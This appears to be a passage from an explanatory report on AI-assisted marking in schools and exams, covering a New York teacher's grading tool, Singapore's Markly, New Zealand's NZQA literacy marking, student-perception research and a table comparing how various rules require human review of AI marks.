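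Judging by Dickinson's account, the OIA has not yet ruled on a case in which AI was openly part of the marking, so this remains a prediction. Universities could prepare for such a case by having academics record a mark before they see the computer's, just as academics record notes first in Jisc's "dual marking". The record would show that an expert had formed a view.

### New York City's guidance and one teacher's tool

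Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher, reports in *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (2026) that under the guidance for New York City's public schools, AI must not replace educators' decision-making. This wording requires an educator to decide the grade but doesn't specify how much of the student's work they must read.

In 2024 Swanson returned from two days of field trips to about 450 ungraded assignments, and he built a program that could draft grades and comments and send them to students without his seeing them. A student later told Swanson that he had been motivated to redo a piece of work by an encouraging comment, which Swanson had never read. The comment was accurate, but Swanson felt that the student had received a teacher's judgement that no teacher had made, and in April 2026 he removed the automatic return.

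The program now puts each draft on a screen where Swanson can edit, reject or return it. He wants review to mean checking the work against the rubric, not clicking "approve". Reviewing 450 assignments would take seven and a half hours at a minute each. At ten seconds each it would take 75 minutes, but ten seconds is hardly enough to check an engineering drawing. Swanson says the process is still fast but gives no figures.

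As further safeguards, an administrator at Swanson's school asked that the syllabus include a notice about the tool for students and parents, and that a teacher regrade by hand any work whose grade a student disputes. Some students have already had points restored, usually because a screenshot had cut off part of the page. Swanson considers it an advantage that students complain more readily about the program than they would about him. His students could question a score by asking him directly, while students in Texas had to rely on their district.

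### Singapore: comments from the computer, grades from the teacher

Singapore's Ministry of Education developed its own tool, Markly. Tushara (2026) reports in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* that geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can now use it, and that some secondary schools are trying it for English, history and social studies. The ministry intends Markly for formative comments.

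Ghazali Abdul Wahab, who leads English teaching at Canberra Secondary School, first marks three to five scripts in detail and feeds them into Markly so that it can imitate his style. The program then comments separately on the content and language of each student's draft. For example, it may suggest a livelier introduction, or explain a grammar mistake and lead the student towards a correction. The ministry says that teachers "review, edit or reject" the suggestions before students see any feedback, and that they remain responsible for it.

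Markly can also give grades, but Ghazali leaves that feature off. He wants students to concentrate on improving their work, and he grades the final version without AI. This also keeps an AI mark from influencing his, though comments on earlier drafts may have shaped his opinion of a student.

His class wrote six drafts of a social media post. He estimates that marking them all by hand would have taken "practically a whole term", and that it takes three weeks with Markly. These estimates measure how soon the class finished, not how many hours he worked, and he would probably never have set six drafts without the tool. In a hypothetical class of 40, six drafts would need 240 sets of comments. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take him eight hours, while writing them himself at ten minutes each would take 40. The tool would therefore save him 32 hours if he would have set six drafts anyway.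 If he would otherwise have set only one, marking it by hand would have taken less than seven hours, so he would spend more time with the tool than without it.

The tool seems to have led to more practice, as the platform did in Brazil. The ministry is still collecting feedback on the pilot and has not yet decided how and when schools will use Markly more widely. It would be most useful for the ministry to publish how often teachers change or reject a suggestion, along with an independent check of the suggestions they accept.

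### New Zealand: people check near the pass mark

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) has used a program to help mark the national Literacy Writing assessment since 2025. RNZ (2025), the public broadcaster, described the plan that April. The program marks first, and people then re-mark the scripts on either side of the pass mark, at least 20,000 items in all. If they disagree with the program, the human mark stands.

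This is routing by consequence, like the rule Texas introduced later that year. It suits a pass-or-fail test particularly well because there is only one boundary, and an error far from it usually doesn't change the result. As in Texas, though, the check might miss a student whom the program wrongly puts far below the pass mark.

In NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, the authority says that the program and other improvements returned results 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner in 2025 than in 2024. Speed was the main aim, so that schools could help students who had failed before their next attempt. NZQA also commissioned outside reviews. The New Zealand Council for Educational Research compared the program's scores from May 2026 with human ones:

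| Measure | Individual criteria | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 79.6% | not reported |
| Within one point | 99.8% | 84.5% |
| Kappa | 0.763 (average) | 0.872 |

Kappa is higher for the total partly because errors on separate criteria cancel out. The council also found that the program scored students equitably across gender, ethnicity and socio-economic background. But these figures describe the whole range of scores. For a pass-or-fail assessment, it matters more how many students would have got a different result if a person had marked them.

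The Post Primary Teachers' Association, the secondary teachers' union, objects to where this may lead. Its president, Chris Abercrombie, said that AI "must support - not replace - teachers' professional judgements", according to Newstalk ZB's *Educators concerned as Govt U-turns on AI*. He also said that students should know when AI marks their work, and that some had told the union they did not want it to. Newstalk ZB's *Educators 'not convinced' AI fit to grade school assessments* (2025) reported that in August 2025 NZQA was confident AI could mark almost all assessments by 2028. The education minister, Erica Stanford, later suggested 2030.

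Abercrombie also finds it confusing that official guidance discourages teachers from using AI for the assessments they mark themselves while the authority phases it in for external ones. The difference can reasonably be defended, because NZQA can test one program on thousands of scripts that people have also marked, while a teacher who pastes thirty essays into a chatbot cannot. The union's objection is stronger against the plan to extend AI to everything, since a good result on one writing test is little evidence that AI can mark a history essay or practical work well.

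### What students accept

Students are generally more willing to practise with a computer's help than to be graded by one. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) asked 155 students on an introductory computing course at an American university to explain in plain English what short pieces of code did. GPT-4 marked the explanations and gave immediate feedback, which students preferred to waiting for feedback from a person. They were also willing to use the program to prepare for exams, but were less keen on having it grade them.

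The study was mainly about disclosure. All the students knew that AI was marking their answers. The researchers also told 81 of them, chosen at random, how they had tested the program, how accurate it had been on each question, and that it was sometimes wrong. On a scale from −2 to 2, this group rated the program's accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.59 for the other students, but was no more willing to let it grade a test.

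So explaining how a program works may make students trust it more without making them accept its grades. The students volunteered for extra credit, and their answers might differ if a real grade were at stake. Orgill and colleagues also found more trust in both groups than earlier studies had, which would have left less room for the explanation to increase it.

Students' comfort is also an unreliable guide to what helps them learn. Orgill and colleagues cite a trial in which students who practised with an automatic grader wrote mathematical proofs that scored 11% better, though only about half were satisfied with the grader. In another trial, students learned less when the grader wrongly accepted their answers, because they rarely suspected a mistake in their favour. Only some students learned less when it wrongly rejected their answers.

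Richard Copeland, a quality assurance manager at a London business school, points to distrust of AI grading among students in South Africa and South Korea. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (2026), he warns that universities' reputations could suffer if students think a computer wrote their feedback. Dickinson is wary of such surveys, because a question about "AI marking" doesn't specify the type of marking, whether a person takes part, or what else the university would do with the money. In Singapore, 15-year-old Chloe Loh said Markly's comments sometimes use complicated terms, while her teacher knows her weak spots and explains them in a way she understands.

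Telling students that "AI may be used" gives them little to act on. Swanson suggests telling them where their work goes and whether anyone uses it to train models. Swanson also suggests saying that AI drafts the comments and grades and the teacher reviews them. A student who knows this can ask the teacher whether she read the essay.

### What each rule requires of the person

| Rule or tool | What a person has to do | Who has to show that people correct wrong marks |
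|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Oversee the system, with the power to override it | Nobody, under Article 14 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a real part in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Nobody, though a student can argue that the part was a token one |
| Ofqual | Make the marking judgement | Not settled |
| English and Welsh universities | Form an expert view, if the university wants protection from complaints | The university, if a student disputes that anyone did |
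| New York City | Make the decision | Nobody, under the wording Swanson reports |
| Singapore's Markly | Review every comment before students see it | Nobody so far |
| New Zealand | Re-mark scripts near the pass mark | Nobody, though NZQA publishes how often program and people agree |

All of these rules give somebody the power to change a mark, but none requires a school to test how well its staff use that power. New Zealand publishes the most evidence, but that evidence covers the program's accuracy, not how well people check its marks.

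Requiring proof that checking works would cost money and would be excessive for homework comments. It need not be a large step for public exams, because English exam boards already mix answers with agreed marks, known as seeds, into the work they send to examiners, and they stop examiners who get too many wrong. If Ofqual ever allowed examiners to work from a computer's suggested marks, boards could plant wrong suggestions on some of the seeds.
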